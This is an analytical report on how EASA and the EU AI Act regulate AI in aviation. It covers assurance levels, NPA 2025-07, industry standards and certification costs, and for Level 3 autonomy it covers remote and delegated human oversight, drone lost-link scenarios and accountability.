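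Safety nets also expose a weakness in the ceilings, which are based only on severity and so exclude systems with very strong evidence along with those that have hardly any. Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic. If engineers rate it that way, the function needs DAL A, and a network that must meet that level is excluded. The developer might argue that the table is a separate conventional item, which allows a lower level for the network. But the table supplies part of the AI constituent's output, so EASA could treat it as part of the constituent and refuse the reduction. An exception for systems whose inputs can all be checked would be reasonable, provided the developer can show that the checked inputs cover the conditions of use.

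### Credit for making flying safer

The classification of failure conditions counts the harm a system can do but not the accidents it might prevent. Proposed Issue 3, the June 2026 draft, would change this with a "net safety benefit". According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, if a developer demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall, the required assurance level could drop by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a fixed minimum, and a dedicated EASA governance board would judge each case.

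A hypothetical system might warn the crew of turbulence so they can tell passengers to fasten their seat belts. If it wrongly reported no turbulence, a few people could be left unbelted and seriously injured, a hazardous effect that would call for DAL B. A one-step reduction would lower the requirement to DAL C, the highest level EASA now accepts for aircraft. If EASA applied that limit to the reduced level, it could accept the system because of its net safety benefit, when it would otherwise exclude it.

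The argument for the reduction is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose turbulence seriously injures people on 50 of the 10 million flights a fleet makes each year. The system would prevent 25 of these events but cause 5 new ones through wrong all-clears:

net benefit = 25 − 5 = 20 fewer events a year

Stricter development might cut the new events from 5 to 1, which would raise the benefit to 24. If it also delayed the system by two years, 40 more events would happen during the delay. The stricter version would prevent 4 more events each year, so it would need ten years to make up for the delay.

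The drop from 5 events to 1 is the weak point in this calculation. Since an assurance level does not correspond to a failure rate, nobody can calculate how much risk lowering it by one step adds. A lower level also means less evidence that the system works, and the claimed benefit depends on that evidence.

Crews may also come to trust the system and leave the seat-belt sign off more often. It might then prevent only 20 events and cause 15, which would reduce the net benefit from 20 to 5. A wrong all-clear also injures different people from those the system protects, including some who would have been belted in without it. Total injuries would still fall, but a regulator could reasonably demand more certainty before accepting that trade-off.

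In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit and that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". These positions are compatible if "safety expectations" refers to the overall level of safety, but they conflict if it refers to the amount of proof required for each function, as it normally has in aircraft certification. The European Cockpit Association takes the second view in Halldale, saying it wants AI certified to the same standards as any other civil aviation system.

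The proposed limits answer some of these objections. They exclude the cases where a mistake in the calculation would do the most harm, and the board can reject a weak estimate. The reduction is easiest to defend where operators can measure the benefit directly and withdraw the system quickly if the benefit fails to appear, and much harder where the benefit depends on assumptions about how crews will react.

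### Shadow operations

The draft also provides for in-service experience. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that developers could run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. Usually, this means the system receives live inputs and produces outputs that the crew does not use.

This would suit the turbulence warning well. The aircraft's accelerometers record whether the turbulence arrived, so nobody has to label the data, and no passenger is at risk from a wrong all-clear. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous all-clears occur on fewer than 5 in 10 million flights, operators would need about 6 million independent flights without a dangerous all-clear. The whole fleet would complete these in a little over seven months, but a single airline with 200,000 flights a year would need 30 years.

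Shadow data are less useful for estimating the benefit. They can show that the system would have warned the crew before 18 of 20 rough patches, but not how often the crew would have acted on the warnings or whether false alarms would have taught the crew to ignore them.

The method also becomes less informative as the AI level rises. When a system designed to steer the aircraft runs in shadow mode, it receives data only from the path the pilot flies. If the system would have turned left and the pilot turned right, the recording does not contain the view after a left turn, and every later output is based on a flight path the system would not have taken. Developers need simulation or supervised trials to get the missing data.

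### Whether criticality alone should govern

Aviation relied on severity as its main measure for decades, and some would prefer to keep it that way. Europe and the United States are still working this out. EASA and the FAA have both issued initial guidance on certifying AI (Christensen et al.).

One argument for basing assurance requirements on severity alone is that the two scales overlap. If removing the pilot already raises a system from DAL C to DAL A, its assurance level reflects the loss of human authority without an AI level. Another argument is that severity depends on physical effects that engineers can investigate, whereas two companies could give the same product different AI levels by describing its tasks differently.

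EASA could also select the human-factors objectives without an AI level. The 14 objectives from HF-10 to HF-23 already depend on how people communicate with the system, and most begin with a condition, such as the use of spoken language or gestures. EASA could write the others in the same way, so that an objective on changing the division of tasks, for example, applies to any system that can change it. Nobody would then have to argue about which level best fits Boeing's auto-taxi system, which has some features of 2B but lacks others.

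A more basic problem with using severity alone is that it indicates how much proof a system needs but not what the developer should prove. Suppose a runway display and a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot are both at DAL C. Both developers have to show that their model works, but only the co-pilot's developer has to show that the pilot always knows who is flying, since confusion about this could cause an accident even if every component works. A careful safety assessment might identify that danger, but the AI level requires the developer to look for it.

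EASA is keeping both scales. It told Halldale that the draft specifications of November 2025 classify AI systems by their authority and use safety impact as an additional criterion. Pilots' representatives want AI only to present options, and the European Cockpit Association warns against rules that could be read as giving it even limited operational authority. On this view, no amount of extra evidence would justify giving AI more authority.

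In its conference paper, EASA uses another slightly different measure, saying that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. Reliance and authority can differ considerably. A pilot with a Level 1A runway display has full authority and can check the display by looking out of the window in clear weather, but may have little other information in poor visibility.

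EASA applies this idea most directly to AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their own work. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which formally demonstrates that users can depend on it. If they use the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. For example, a program that labels runway images might not need qualification if engineers independently checked every label. If they checked only one image in a hundred, they would be relying on the program for the other 99, so it would need qualification even though the engineers could still overrule any label.

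## From guidance to binding rules and industry standards

EASA's concept papers are not binding, so the agency needs other instruments to turn its objectives into requirements. These instruments differ considerably in legal force.

### What can bind a developer

| Instrument | Who issues it | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Parliament and Council, or the Commission under powers they give it | Binds everyone it covers |
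| Certification or detailed specifications | EASA | Not law by themselves, but bind a project once they form part of its agreed requirements |
| Acceptable means of compliance (AMC) | EASA | Offer one accepted way to comply; the developer may propose another |
| Guidance material | EASA | Explains the requirements and creates no duty |
| Special condition | EASA, usually for one project | Binds that applicant |
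| Certification review item | EASA, in discussion with the applicant | Records an open question and its settlement; binds only through a requirement it contains |
| Concept paper | EASA | None, unless EASA puts its content into one of the other instruments |

If the company with the runway display doesn't want to calculate a generalisation bound, EASA can't enforce objective LM-04 directly, but it can open a certification review item in which both sides set out their positions. If EASA concludes that the existing rules don't cover the risk, it can write a special condition that requires the company to show how much worse the model could perform in service than in testing. The company can still argue for a different method from the one in the concept paper.

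Each applicant negotiates its special conditions separately, so two companies with similar displays could face different demands. General specifications would reduce this risk and let developers estimate the work before they apply.

### Projects so far

EASA expected its first approvals by now. Dubois reports in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that the agency's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said in October 2024 that its framework would allow certification of a Level 1 system in 2025. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA lists its publications and research but names no system that it has approved or refused. AVweb's account of the agency's AI conference that month describes demonstrations but mentions no approvals.

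The best-documented projects are innovation partnerships, in which EASA and a company study a possible system before any application for certification. EASA's 2025 conference programme included two, Boeing's auto-taxi system and a Lufthansa Group troubleshooting assistant that uses a large language model (EASA, 2025). Such projects help EASA test its objectives on real designs, but they don't show that a system can pass certification.

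The same caution applies to the "AI Olympics" at the 2026 conference. EASA selected ten finalists from 50 submissions, and attendees voted on the medals. One finalist, Xcert AI, helps engineers work through certification requirements. According to AVweb, another analyses aviation safety reports. Neither tool flies an aircraft, which suggests that some of the earliest uses of AI in aviation will be in offices rather than cockpits.

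Higher AI levels may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and approvals at 3B in 2050. If he is right, EASA is drafting specifications for Level 2 systems about a decade before it expects to approve one.

### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI in many industries. Most of them don't apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, the main EU law on civil aviation safety. The Commission must now take the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components.

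EASA drafts aviation requirements that reflect the Act, the Commission adopts any changes to its own regulations, and EASA or a national authority then checks a developer's product under aviation law. The developer doesn't need a second approval from the bodies that assess other high-risk products under the Act.

The phrase "take into account" gives the Commission some freedom. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends both laws, states that the Commission should consider aviation's technical and regulatory features and leave the sector's existing system of approval and enforcement in place. EASA can therefore translate a requirement into aviation terms, but it would struggle to justify a framework that ignored a requirement altogether.

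The Omnibus also extends this duty to more fields. Article 108 originally covered the Basic Regulation's provisions on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. The new law adds seven articles on pilot training, air operations, aerodromes, and air traffic controllers and their training. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, had treated aerodromes as an additional field outside Article 108. Rules for an AI system that detects debris on a runway, for example, could now come under the same duty as rules for one on board an aircraft.

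But the duty applies only to safety components, and the Omnibus narrows that term. According to its explanatory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for user assistance, performance optimisation, automation or convenience do not have a safety function, even if they are part of a regulated product.

This test differs from both of EASA's scales. The imagined system that chooses an airliner's cruise speed to save fuel would have no safety function in this sense, although it is at Level 2A. Boeing's auto-taxi system is harder to classify because its main purpose may be automation, but it also has to avoid other vehicles, and a failure could injure people. EASA's assurance level would reflect that risk of injury whatever purpose the manufacturer stated. Aviation authorities therefore need their own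 classification even where the AI Act's duty doesn't apply.

### What Article 14 demands

Article 14 of the Act concerns human oversight. A high-risk system has to let people oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its degree of autonomy and the context. Risk and autonomy correspond roughly to EASA's assurance level and AI level. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

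- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

For the auto-taxi system, the crew would need to know which obstacles the laser sensor can miss and be able to take over the steering. Braking usually makes a taxiing aircraft safe, but an aircraft that stops while crossing an active runway may be in another aircraft's path. The developer would therefore have to define a safe way to stop for each part of the route.

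Article 14 also does not specify how well people must oversee the system in practice. A radiologist may know about over-reliance and still accept a wrong suggestion, as many did in the mammogram experiment. EASA's aim that cross-checks be at least as effective as those between two people is more demanding, because a developer has to measure what people do as well as what the system lets them do.

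At Level 2, the end user is present and can intervene, so EASA can translate most of Article 14 into requirements for displays, training and controls. The draft specifications do not cover oversight without a human present, which is a harder problem.

### From the Act's articles to EASA's objectives

The other requirements also have counterparts in Issue 2, although the match is approximate.

| AI Act | Main requirement | Closest objectives in Issue 2 |
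|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | SA-01, SRM-01, SRM-02 |
| Article 10 | Use relevant and representative data, and examine them for bias and gaps | DA-04, DM-01 to DM-08 |
| Article 13 | Give users the information they need to interpret outputs and know the system's limits | EXP-10 to EXP-19, HF-15 |
| Article 14 | Make effective human oversight possible | EXP-04 to EXP-07, HF-01 to HF-34 |
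| Article 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | LM-04, LM-09 to LM-14, IMP-08 to IMP-10, and the information security objectives |

The two schemes differ most in how they scale their requirements. Under the Act, a system is either high-risk or not, and the articles in the table apply to every high-risk system. EASA varies the evidence it requires by AI level and assurance level.

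This grading also creates a possible gap, because Article 13 has no exception for systems that only display information, while EASA's operational explainability objectives start at Level 1B. The existing flight-deck rules can probably fill the gap on large aeroplanes, but EASA would need something else for an air traffic controller's display.

Article 10 goes beyond EASA's usual concern with safety by also requiring developers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. In aviation, the same fault can be both unsafe and discriminatory. Suppose a speech-recognition system misunderstands 1% of radio calls from pilots with one accent and 5% from pilots with another. If each accent accounts for half the calls, the average error rate is 3%, which hides both the safety problem for the second group and the unequal treatment. The developer would find these problems by measuring errors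 separately for each accent, much as the runway developer has to measure them for each weather condition.

### What EASA proposes in NPA 2025-07

EASA published NPA 2025-07 to turn these requirements into aviation specifications. The draft covers AI that learns from data, at Levels 1 and 2, but not symbolic AI or Level 3.

The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the NPA's full title, which names three layers: detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance (AMC), and guidance material. In a hypothetical example, a detailed specification could require test data to represent the declared operating conditions. An AMC could then list counting the examples for each condition as an acceptable way to show this, and the guidance could explain why counting becomes impractical when there are many parameters. The developer could propose another method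 but would still have to show that the data were representative.

This division is the most important change from Issue 2, a single non-binding paper in which EASA both sets out what developers should achieve and suggests how to achieve it. Machine learning methods are changing quickly, so it makes sense to keep them in the layers that leave developers a choice.

The draft also keeps EASA's two scales. Slides EASA presented in November 2025 mark individual objectives as starting at Level 1 or Level 2, so the AI level still helps determine which ones apply.

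The same slides show that EASA kept several ethics objectives unchanged, including one on environmental impact, but moved the one on over-reliance to human factors and the one on interaction with the AI to explainability. Moving over-reliance matters because engineers can measure it in simulator trials, but may settle for a written assessment if they treat it only as an ethical question.

EASA told Halldale that organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. Systems could not learn during operation. If recordings showed that a runway model performed poorly in snow, the developer could retrain it offline, but the operator could install the new version only after a controlled and documented change. The old version would keep making the same mistakes until then, so the operator might have to switch it off in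 snow.

Bailey writes in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that EASA's proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the consultation would last three months from 10 November 2025, but comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA's replies were still pending, so the reactions known so far come from what organisations have said elsewhere.

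In Halldale, the regulatory affairs team at CAE, which makes flight simulators and trains pilots, describes the framework as independent of any particular technology. It expects developers to complete a comprehensive risk assessment before they request authorisation, covering hazards specific to AI as well as ordinary failures. The European Cockpit Association opposes giving AI any authority. It also wants developers to use pilots' operational data only with the pilots' collective consent, and wants a legal agreement that compensates pilots for the data's commercial value.

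The association's demands on data affect safety as well as pay. Developers need recordings from unusual flights to find gaps in a model's training, and pilots may be less willing to share them if employers could use them for discipline. Safeguards against punitive use would therefore probably improve the data. Paying pilots for the data's commercial value is a separate question, because a model can be equally safe whether or not its developer pays them.

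### Why the draft binds nobody yet

If EASA adopted NPA 2025-07, most developers would still not have to follow it. The agency designed the specifications as a general framework, and a second proposal has to connect them to the rules for each field. For example, it could add them to the requirements for certifying aircraft or approving air traffic equipment.

EASA's terms of reference divide this work into four subtasks: the general framework, general AMC and guidance, adaptations for the fields named in Article 108, and adaptations for other fields. They list 17 regulations or regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness and drones to pilot licensing and ground handling.

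EASA can issue specifications and AMC by itself, but it can only recommend that the Commission amend an EU regulation. The general specifications could therefore be ready years before every field has a rule that refers to them. EASA had planned the second proposal for 2026, but in September AVweb still described it as a future step. Until rules refer to the specifications, special conditions remain the main way to make the objectives binding on an aircraft project.

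The legislators have already changed the surrounding EU law. They adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. Its new dates can be misleading for aviation:

- **27 July 2026:** Article 108 starts to apply, six days earlier than under the original Act.
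- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk requirements start to apply to uses the Act lists separately, such as certain biometric systems.
- **2 August 2028:** they start to apply to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

The last date is not a deadline for EASA to finish its aviation rules. The duty in the Basic Regulation arises when the Commission adopts a relevant rule, and the law doesn't specify when the Commission must do so. For machinery, by contrast, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union require the Commission to adopt AI safety requirements that apply by 2 August 2028.

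The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), cites late technical standards and delays in appointing authorities as reasons for the delay elsewhere. Aviation already has experienced authorities, but it also lacks finished standards for AI.

The Omnibus could still help developers gather evidence sooner, because it lets EU countries permit real-world tests of AI in sectors such as aviation. A country that permits them has to adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. The tests should also comply with aviation law, so a developer testing an auto-taxi system at an airport would need whatever permission the aviation rules require.

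### The industry standard

EASA's specifications will also need detailed engineering methods, which the agency usually takes from industry standards. Two committees are jointly writing a standard for AI. One is WG-114 of EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, and the other is G-34 of SAE International, its American partner. The standard will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, just as the software standard is called ED-12C in Europe and DO-178C in the United States.

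The first issue, still a draft in 2025, covers only supervised learning, while EASA's draft, NPA 2025-07, also covers unsupervised learning. The standard describes how to develop and verify the part of a product that contains the model. The runway display's developer would use it to plan the data collection, training and tests, then follow the established standards for ordinary software and hardware.

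In a standard of this kind, the assurance level assigned in the safety assessment determines the rigour required. The standard appears to have no equivalent of EASA's AI levels, because it covers how the product is engineered rather than how much authority its user has. This would let American and European companies share most of their learning assurance even if their regulators disagree about how to classify human authority. A developer seeking approval in Europe would still need EASA's AI level to determine what work on explainability and human-AI teaming is required.

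After the committees publish the standard, EASA would still have to recognise it before it could bind anyone, for instance in an AMC, as it did for ED-12C. EASA could accept only part of the standard, or add conditions where the standard falls short of the specifications.

### The cost of proof

Much of the cost of producing this evidence doesn't depend on how many products a company sells. Suppose a developer spends €2 million on data, tests and documents for a cockpit display. That is €1,000 per aircraft across 2,000 aircraft, but €50,000 per aircraft for a specialist type with a fleet of 40, which could make the display unaffordable even if it would prevent accidents.

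Small companies may also have to pay for the evidence before they know whether EASA will accept it, while a large manufacturer can afford several years of discussion with the authority. EU legislators have accepted a version of this argument for the AI Act, acknowledging that delays in developing standards and setting up authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

EASA's answer, as it told Halldale, is that its framework lets low-risk applications advance faster and reserves the strongest safeguards for the most critical ones. In its conference paper, EASA also recommends early, non-binding technical discussions, in which the authority asks about the system's function, limits, data and human role before discussing detailed approval routes. A developer could learn from these discussions that its design would need DAL B, and change the design before spending the €2 million.

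This is a good defence of grading the evidence, but it doesn't answer the cost objection. Issue 2 requires the full trustworthiness analysis for every application, even minor ones. Suppose that analysis costs €200,000, and the remaining work costs €1.8 million for a demanding system and €300,000 for a simple one. The simple system then costs €500,000 in total instead of €2 million, but the fixed cost of the analysis makes up 40% of that. Reusable templates and published examples of accepted evidence would help small developers most, because they would reduce this fixed cost without lowering the safety requirements.

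Nobody can yet tell how large these costs will be. EASA planned only a "light" impact assessment for the rulemaking, and the costs will depend heavily on the second proposal and on how much evidence authorities accept in the first few projects.

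## Level 3 and what replaces the human on the spot

EASA's draft specifications stop at Level 2, where a person is present to oversee the system. At Level 3, the overseer is elsewhere or there is none. EASA's proposals for this level appear only in Proposed Issue 3, the draft concept paper of June 2026.

### What full authority changes

In that draft, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a Level 3 system has full authority to make decisions and carry them out, whereas the human is still predominantly responsible at Level 2B. At Level 3A a person can step in after an alert, and at Level 3B no human takes part.

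Suppose a delivery drone finds a construction crane across its route. At Level 2, the operator watches the drone and can stop it from turning left or right around the crane. A 3A drone goes around the crane by itself, and the operator hears about it only if the drone can't find a safe path. A 3B drone has to deal with that case itself too. The step from 3A to 3B therefore adds the hardest decisions, which a 3A system can pass to a person.

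People still decide whether the drone flies, where it may go and in what weather. For the flight itself, the draft adds two kinds of oversight: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system alerts them, and delegated oversight, in which a separate machine does the monitoring. EASA also limits the draft to AI built for specific tasks, because it considers general-purpose intelligence currently impossible to certify.

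### Remote oversight

Remote oversight works only if a series of steps all succeed. The system has to detect the problem, and the alert has to reach the operator. The operator then has to understand the situation and act in time. With invented but fairly generous probabilities for the four steps:

P(successful intervention) = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.83

About one problem in six would go uncorrected. Even a perfect operator would raise the share corrected only to 97%, because the first two steps happen before the operator can act. The function that raises the alert therefore needs strong evidence of its own.

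The number of operators matters too. Suppose one person is responsible for 30 drones, each drone raises an alert once every 50 flight hours, and each alert takes three minutes to resolve. The fleet produces an alert about every 100 minutes, and the chance that a second drone raises an alert during those three minutes is about 3%. But if fog covers the whole area, all 30 drones may raise an alert at once, and the operator would reach the last one after 87 minutes.

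Average alert rates are therefore a poor basis for deciding how many drones one person can supervise. Each drone also needs a safe way to wait, or to land without help, so part of the 3B problem already exists at 3A.

### Delegated oversight

For delegated oversight, EASA proposes an independent "operational oversight system" that emulates a watchful human. Its job is broader than that of the monitors developers already add as safety risk mitigation. The monitor on the runway display, for example, checks only where the model marks the runway, while a watchful person would also consider the weather, the remaining fuel and the state of the destination, then choose what to do.

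The last column of this table is an interpretation of what emulating such a person would involve.

| | Ordinary safety monitor | Remote operator | Operational oversight system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it watches | One output or limit | Alerts, then the flight concerned | The whole operation |
| What triggers intervention | A value outside its limit | An alert | A combination of conditions that makes it unsafe to continue |
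| Response | Fixed in advance | Anything the controls allow | A choice among responses approved in advance |
| Main weakness | Problems for which nobody set a limit | Dependence on the alert, the radio link and attention | Flaws it shares with the system it watches |

### A drone loses its link

A drone carries blood samples between two hospitals 12 km apart at 15 metres per second. A person supervises it remotely. The drone's model uses camera images to keep track of flat, empty ground where the drone could land in an emergency. The training images contain no snow, but it snowed this morning. After 9 km, the model marks a snow-covered pond as a good landing site.

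A drone's detector flags the images as unfamiliar, and two seconds later the drone alerts its operator. Two seconds after that, before the operator has opened the video, the drone passes behind a hill and loses its radio link. Remote oversight has stopped working, even though the detector, the alert and the operator all performed as the designers expected.

Two obvious fixed responses to a lost link would fail here. Returning to the starting point would take ten minutes, and the drone's battery will last six. Landing immediately would put the drone in the pond, because it would use the site chosen by the model, which is the component that caused the alert.

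An oversight system could compare the drone's remaining battery range with the distance to each landing place that people approved before the flight. The destination is 3 km ahead, or 200 seconds away, and the drone can land there using satellite positioning and a radio beacon. The oversight system therefore ignores the model's landing sites and lets the drone continue. During those 200 seconds, the drone has no trustworthy place to land if a motor fails. The developer has to include that risk in the safety assessment.

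A simpler device, the flight termination system, would end the flight without taking any of this into account. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), which amends the agency's guidance on drone operations, includes these systems for use in emergencies. Ending this flight would protect people elsewhere but could drop the drone on whoever is below.

Conventional software could make the better choice, since it needs only the drone's position, its battery charge, the list of approved sites and the detector's alert. It would do worse if a snowplough had just piled snow on the hospital's landing pad. The hospital might have phoned a human operator about the snow, but the oversight system can't receive such reports unless its designers provided a way to.

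The handover can also go wrong if the drone and the operator's console use different timeouts. Suppose the drone treats the link as lost after four seconds of silence, while the console waits ten. For six seconds, the console shows a working connection to a drone that has already switched to delegated oversight. If the operator presses "land now" during that time, a badly designed system might store the command and deliver it when the link returns, with the drone above a busy road. The developer can prevent this by making old commands expire and defining who has authority after reconnection.

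The drone's AI level also depends on what decides its response to a lost link. If the AI decides, its highest capability would arguably belong at 3B, even though an operator supervises most of the flight. If separate conventional software decides, the developer could argue that the drone stays at 3A, because conventional subsystems don't count in the classification.

### What the oversight system has to prove

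Independence matters most. Let p be the probability that the main system makes a dangerous decision on a flight, s the share of those decisions whose cause also disables the oversight system, and m the share of the others that it misses. Then

P(uncorrected decision) = p × [s + (1 − s) × m]

If p is 1 in 10,000 and the oversight system misses 1% of dangerous decisions, the chance that a dangerous decision gets through is 1 in a million, provided the two failures are fully independent. If 20% of dangerous decisions have a cause that also makes the oversight system miss them, the chance rises to about 1 in 48,000. Cutting the miss rate for the other 80% from 1% to 0.1% lowers it only to about 1 in 50,000, so the developer would gain far more by removing shared causes.

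Some of these are physical, such as a common camera or power supply. Others arise during design. Two teams can write separate software but work from the same list of hazards. If nobody put snow on that list, neither system has any protection against it. In the example, the drone's detector happened to flag the snow as unfamiliar. If the detector had missed it, nothing would have triggered the oversight system to reject the pond.

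The developer also has to show how often the oversight system intervenes when it should. To show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, the system would have to handle 299 independent dangerous situations without a miss. Ordinary flights produce very few such situations, so most would come from simulation, and the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces real conditions.

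Unnecessary interventions need testing as well. In a million flights, the main system in this calculation makes 100 dangerous decisions. If one in ten of those would injure somebody, the oversight system prevents nearly all of the ten injuries. But if the oversight system also orders an unnecessary emergency landing on one flight in 1,000, and one such landing in 100 injures somebody, it causes ten injuries. A more cautious oversight system could make flying less safe, because it would order more of these landings.

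Under EASA's current ceilings, an oversight system at DAL A or B would have to use conventional software, which is easier to verify than a learned model but can respond only to conditions its designers described. A learned system might come closer to emulating a person by recognising more kinds of trouble, but it would also have more in common with the system it is supposed to check, and the developer would have to verify a second model as well as the first.

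### Whether a machine can provide human oversight

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA designed both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. The claim is plausible for remote oversight if the operator has enough time and information, but it needs more argument for delegated oversight.

The case for it is that the article's purpose is to prevent harm, and a machine that responds in half a second may prevent more harm than a person who needs 20 seconds to understand an alert. People also choose the machine's limits and responses, and can withdraw it from service.

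When EASA presented its first concept paper, the agency's Guillaume Soudain said of its AI levels that "none of these cases will fully escape human oversight" (Aviation Week, *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*). He said full oversight of the design phase was a prerequisite at every level, and that Level 3B would also require extremely powerful safety and security analyses and an ethics-based assessment.

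But oversight of the design ends before the flight begins, and Article 14 concerns the period when the system is in use. A machine can stop a drone, but the article's warning about over-reliance makes no sense when applied to a machine overseer. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a system overseen only by a machine is not under human oversight.

EASA has a better legal argument. Aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, so EASA can defend delegated oversight as a suitable adaptation of the article for aircraft without claiming that it is human oversight. EASA would then have to explain why the adaptation protects people as well as Article 14 would.

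Human oversight at a slower pace would strengthen that explanation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, describes an example from air traffic control. Experienced controllers, such as supervisors, continually test the AI's performance, compare notes across sectors to find common errors, and decide in which situations to use it. They need technical training in AI and software as well as experience controlling traffic.

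The drone operator could do something similar. Nobody could have helped the drone behind the hill, but an analyst who saw 12 alerts about snow in one morning could ground the fleet until the developer had retrained the model. People would then oversee the system over hours of use, while the machine would make the decisions that can't wait more than seconds. This arrangement comes much closer to meeting Article 14 than delegated oversight alone, although it still gives nobody control over an individual flight.

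### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the drone reaches the hospital, lands on the pile of snow, tips over and injures a porter. The remote operator never had a chance to intervene, and the machine that decided to land there can't be held accountable. The manufacturer can point out that the operating company approved the landing pad, and the company can reply that the manufacturer's system chose to use it in snow.

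Yi (2026), in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation*, describes this problem for air taxis, where a person can be formally responsible for an outcome without the time, information or technical means to control it. Yi wants accountability to cover everyone in the chain of decisions, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the regulator who approved the operation and the supervisor who was expected to intervene.

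Each of the five members of the chain can blame the others, so the chain needs to be more specific. Yi suggests sorting decisions in advance into those the system may make by itself, those that need human confirmation, and emergency decisions that it may make alone but that people review afterwards. For the drone, these might be a detour around a cloud, a flight outside the approved corridor, and an emergency landing. If the operating company and the manufacturer also agreed which of them is responsible for each decision on the list, the injured porter would at least know whom to ask. The list would also need a rule for lost links, because a drone that has lost its link can't get human confirmation.

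Investigators could use such a list only if they knew what happened. Yi wants these systems to record the information they received, the alternatives they considered and the reasons for their choice. Yi also wants regulators to treat each handover between operator and machine as a governed event. In the example, the log would have to show that the console displayed a working connection for six seconds after the drone stopped receiving commands.

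EASA has not settled who remains responsible for a decision or action in advanced automation. Its 2026 conference paper suggests that authorities ask applicants this question, but does not answer it. The European Cockpit Association says in Halldale that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority and always bear ultimate responsibility. That would keep responsibility and control with the same people, but it would also rule out Level 3.

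### The human as a safety layer

Without a crew, engineers can no longer give a failure a less severe rating on the grounds that a pilot would correct it. The developer of a Level 3 system therefore has to find every place where the safety assessment relies on a person, then either provide a replacement for what that person does or accept a more severe rating.

The best evidence of how hard this is comes from a study of airliners with fewer pilots. According to the aviation magazine FLYER, EASA commissioned the study with Horizon Europe funding, and a consortium led by NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, carried it out. It covered two concepts. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot flies alone for part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), there may be only one pilot for the whole flight.

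EASA wanted a framework for assessing the risk of eMCO and an investigation of its key hazards and ways to reduce them, but only a preliminary analysis of the main hazards for SiPO. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) presents that analysis. The benchmark was a level of safety at least equivalent to that of today's crews. The work included the hazards of normal cruise flight and the effects of rest on board, with attention to fatigue, pilot incapacitation and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking).

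The researchers concluded that equivalent safety for eMCO "can currently not be demonstrated", according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking among the risks that today's cockpits could not adequately reduce. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* carries a notice that it expresses the contractor's opinion, but the agency acted on the result by pausing its work towards new rules, as AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports.

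Single-pilot cruise is a problem if the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated, even though little usually happens in cruise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this happens once per million flight hours. An airline with 100,000 flights a year, each with three hours of single-pilot cruise, would have one such case about every three years. If the resting pilot needs ten minutes to wake up, reach the controls and understand the situation, the aircraft covers 75 nautical miles at 450 knots with nobody in charge. With two pilots at the controls, the other one takes over within seconds.

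The study did not test a Level 3 system, and a pilot remained on board throughout. It also failed to demonstrate equal safety, which is weaker than proving greater danger. But even with one pilot present, the study could not show that existing technology replaced what the second pilot contributes. A developer who removes everybody would have to show that technology replaces the remaining pilot as well.

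AVweb's list of what flight decks would need before EASA reconsiders gives some idea of how much work replacing the pilot would take. It includes autonomous safety backups and systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. Without a pilot, some of these, such as workload management, would be unnecessary. Others would matter more, because no pilot would be there to notice smoke or a passenger trying to open a door.

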